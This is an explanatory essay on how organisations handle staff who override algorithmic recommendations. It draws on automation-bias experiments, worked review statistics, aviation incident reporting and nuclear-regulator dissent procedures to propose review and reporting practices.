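The strongest evidence for holding people accountable for outcomes comes from a ten-month forecasting tournament. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for process shared knowledge in a way that helped other forecasters more. Holding people accountable for both gave some of each benefit.

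Outcomes are a good basis for judging a system, or a person with many comparable decisions and known results, but a single override is better judged by the reasons for it. A forecasting question eventually has an answer that everyone can see, whatever the forecaster predicted, but a bail decision often doesn't, and a nurse may override an alert only a few times a month.

If a form accepts "professional judgement" as a reason for disagreeing, people will soon write little else. Organisations should ask for a fact about the case, and how they word the request may matter too. Patil and colleagues point out that "we ask that you explain" suggests a different relationship from "you will be required to explain", although researchers haven't yet fully investigated such effects.

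### A second reader for serious disagreements

Some disagreements are too dangerous to leave to one person. A hospital might ask a second reader to review the scan whenever a mistake could kill someone and the radiologist's first judgement differs from the software's. It should do so even if the radiologist now wants to follow the software, because the first judgement may have been right.

The European Data Protection Supervisor distinguishes two ways of organising the *four-eyes principle*, under which two people consider each case. In the sequential version, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In the parallel version, each person judges the case without knowing the other's judgement. The parallel version is better for settling a disagreement, provided that the second person doesn't see the software's output either.

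The importance of hiding that output is clear from experiments that Skitka, in *Automation*, conducted for NASA. In the first, 80 students monitored a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid. The aid overlooked six events out of 100. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students obeyed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges contradicting the aid were always accurate. (They still did better overall than students without the aid, which is why nobody should simply remove it.)

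*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka and colleagues, tested whether working with a partner reduces the errors people make with an automated aid. Two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss what the aid missed and to follow its wrong instructions. This suggests that a colleague who glances at the aid's flag and countersigns the report adds very little protection. Both crew members could see the aid, so the experiment did not test a second reader who works without it.

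If 100 of the office's 1,000 disagreements were serious and each second reading took 15 minutes, the second readings would take 25 hours a year. But a colleague who receives only disputed cases will know that something is wrong with each one. Mixing in 100 undisputed cases would hide which ones are disputed and double the time to 50 hours.

A second reader helps less if the first reader is their boss, or if the patient can't wait. The organisation also has to say beforehand who makes the final decision if the readers disagree with each other, and that person should answer for it. Otherwise each may assume the other is checking.

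### Reviewing both kinds of decision

The welfare office now wants to know how good its 10,000 decisions were. Reviewers examine all 400 overrides and a random sample of 400 decisions that followed the recommendation.

| | Overrides | Followed recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the year | 400 | 9,600 |
| Decisions reviewed | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong among those reviewed | 120 | 20 |
| Estimated wrong in the whole year | 120 | 480 |

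If the reviewers had looked only at overrides, they would have found 120 mistakes, all made by people who disagreed with the software. But they also found 20 mistakes in a sample of 400 decisions that followed the software. That 5% rate suggests about 480 mistakes among all 9,600 such decisions, or four in five of the office's estimated 600 mistakes. The true number could plausibly lie between about 310 and 730, but even 310 is far more than the 120 found among overrides.

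Overrides reduced the office's total mistakes, even though they were wrong 30% of the time and the recommendations staff followed were wrong only 5% of the time. A manager could not fairly use these rates to argue against overriding, because people override in difficult cases. Since every answer is yes or no, the software was right in the 120 cases where the override was wrong, and wrong in the other 280. If staff had always followed it, the office would have made 480 + 280 = 760 mistakes instead of 600.

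A review that looks only at overrides can also blame the wrong person. Suppose two caseworkers each handle 1,000 similar cases, 76 of which the software gets wrong. Both are right in 70% of their overrides, but one overrides far more often.

| | Overrides | Wrong overrides | Wrong recommendations followed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First caseworker | 80 | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Second caseworker | 10 | 3 | 69 | 72 |

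A manager who saw only the overrides would count 24 mistakes against the first caseworker and three against the second, and might send the first, who is the better caseworker, for retraining.

These tables count wrong decisions, but the second condition of safe disagreement is about careless ones. To judge whether a decision was careful, reviewers should see the file as it stood when the person decided, without learning how the case ended. *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) describes a study in which 112 anaesthetists assessed cases where a patient had come to harm. Changing only the injury, from temporary to permanent, lowered the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points.

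Suppose the reviewers find 60 careless decisions among all 400 overrides, and another 60 in a sample of 400 from the 9,600 cases where people followed the software. That sample suggests about 1,440 careless decisions to follow it. Most of these probably turned out fine, so a review that began with complaints would rarely find them. Someone else can later match the reviewers' findings with the outcomes to see how the software is performing.

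At ten minutes a file, reviewing 800 decisions takes about 133 hours, while all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700. EDPS warns that sampling finds mistakes only after they have affected people, and does not help those whose files the reviewers didn't pick. It may also miss a fault that affects a small group, so EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups and include more of the risky or uncertain cases. The office would then have to weight its results before estimating a total.

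Reviews are harder when the outcome never becomes visible. If a defendant is detained, for example, no one can see what they would have done if released. Airport security offers a partial solution. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fake weapons to real X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A court or hospital could similarly add recommendations it knows are wrong to practice cases and see who disagrees, although people may be more willing to disagree in an exercise than in a real dispute. It shouldn't do this with live cases unless it can reliably correct the decision before anyone acts on it.

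Reviewers appointed by the people who bought the software may prefer to find fault with the staff rather than with the software. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux to rotate reviewers, involve several people in each judgement and publish tests of how well the oversight works.

### Who should see the override data

Among the 280 correct overrides, perhaps 60 concern people with two part-time jobs, whose wages the software adds up wrongly. No caseworker would notice this from three or four cases, but the team that maintains the software could find it in an afternoon. That team needs the case details, the reasons for the overrides and the confirmed results, but not the caseworkers' names.

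Managers shouldn't receive individual override rates for routine appraisals. A caseworker who expects a high rate to count against them will stop overriding, or will change the inputs until the software agrees. The Right to Override Act would legally restrict sharing such data, but an employer can adopt a similar rule and still make sure careless people get help. Reviewers would be able to look up who made a decision, but would do so only if they found the decision careless, whether or not it followed the recommendation.

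The caseworkers' names also help detect discrimination. If one caseworker rejects the software's favourable recommendations twice as often for applicants with foreign names, Gaudeul and colleagues would want someone to notice. Reviewers can check for this without sending everyone's figures to their managers. If the maintenance team retrains the software as though every override were correct, the software will learn the caseworkers' 120 mistakes and any prejudices behind them.

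Someone also has to act on the data, and organisations can easily fail to assign this job. Adensamer and colleagues call such a gap a "responsibility vacuum". They worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to write guidelines for employers and works councils and to build a prototype digital tool called Vera. Vera helps an organisation map who is responsible for introducing, using and evaluating its software, and shows where responsibilities conflict or are missing.

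This arrangement makes some bad work harder to spot. If the office has 25 caseworkers, a sample of 400 followed recommendations averages only 16 per caseworker. Reviewers can partly make up for this by looking for decisions made faster than anyone could read the file, as long as they check both accepted and rejected recommendations. The bigger danger is that if a manager breaks the rule even once by using an override rate in a disciplinary hearing, staff will have little reason to believe the promise again. The employer also can't promise that a court will never order it to hand over the records.

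### Reporting a fault in the system

Override data reveal a fault in an algorithm only if people override its recommendations. People who notice a general problem also need a way to report it, which aviation has had for half a century.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about their approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon began collecting confidential reports, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports.

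NASA removes names and other identifying details from reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System before sharing the findings. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, though it can still record the violation. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

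In a *just culture*, an organisation doesn't punish people for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but does punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. EU Regulation 376/2014 applies this principle to employers in aviation, largely barring them from penalising staff for what they report. For doubtful cases, the psychologist James Reason proposed asking whether a similarly qualified colleague might have done the same in the same situation. If several radiologists would have dismissed an algorithm's flag, punishing one of them for doing so won't protect the next patient. Somebody still has to decide what counts as gross negligence, and staff won't trust the system if that person is the manager they are complaining about.

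Much of this transfers well to algorithmic advice. Hundreds of hospitals may use the same bleed detector, so one radiologist's discovery could help all of them, just as the United crew's discovery could have helped TWA. An independent body could collect the reports, and hospitals could promise not to discipline anyone for submitting one.

Other parts of aviation's incident-reporting system don't transfer to hospitals or welfare agencies. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but a hospital can't waive a patient's right to sue or stop a medical board from investigating. Anonymity is also harder to preserve, because investigators may need the scan, the time and the software version to understand the fault, and those details may be enough to identify the radiologist. Pilots usually notice a near miss at once, but a caseworker may never learn that a debt calculation was wrong, and so may never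 report it.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published non-binding guidance that recommends voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events involving AI, through channels such as existing patient safety organisations. Published results from organisations that have tried such reporting for AI, or most of the practices above, are still hard to find, so the case for them rests largely on experiments and evidence from other industries.

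A confidential report may lead to a warning to others, but the person who sent it can't insist on an answer. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with the agency's position on a technical or safety matter can get one by filing a *differing professional opinion*. A small panel that wasn't involved in the original decision examines the opinion. The panel normally includes someone from a list the employee has proposed. A senior manager then decides and explains the decision in writing, and the employee can appeal. The rules forbid retaliation.

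In 2013 Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure to argue that newly studied earthquake faults meant the plant no longer complied with its licence. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. He did get a reasoned answer from people who had studied the question, which Colleen Taylor did not get when she warned about Robodebt. But the panel and the people who heard the appeal all worked for the agency he was challenging, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt their independence.

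A large welfare agency could copy most of this procedure. A caseworker would submit examples of the fault to a panel, which would have to include someone who understood the software and someone who understood the benefit rules. The agency would also need a contract requiring the developer to give the panel test results and technical details. Otherwise, the panel might have only the complaint to examine. A small office could share a panel with others that use the same software.

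The procedure is slow, which matters more when software processes cases every day. If a panel takes 17 weeks and the fault affects 20 claimants a week, 340 people will receive a wrong decision before the panel reports. The agency should decide within days whether the complaint is plausible enough to suspend the software's recommendations for that type of case. If it is, caseworkers should decide those cases themselves until the panel has finished.
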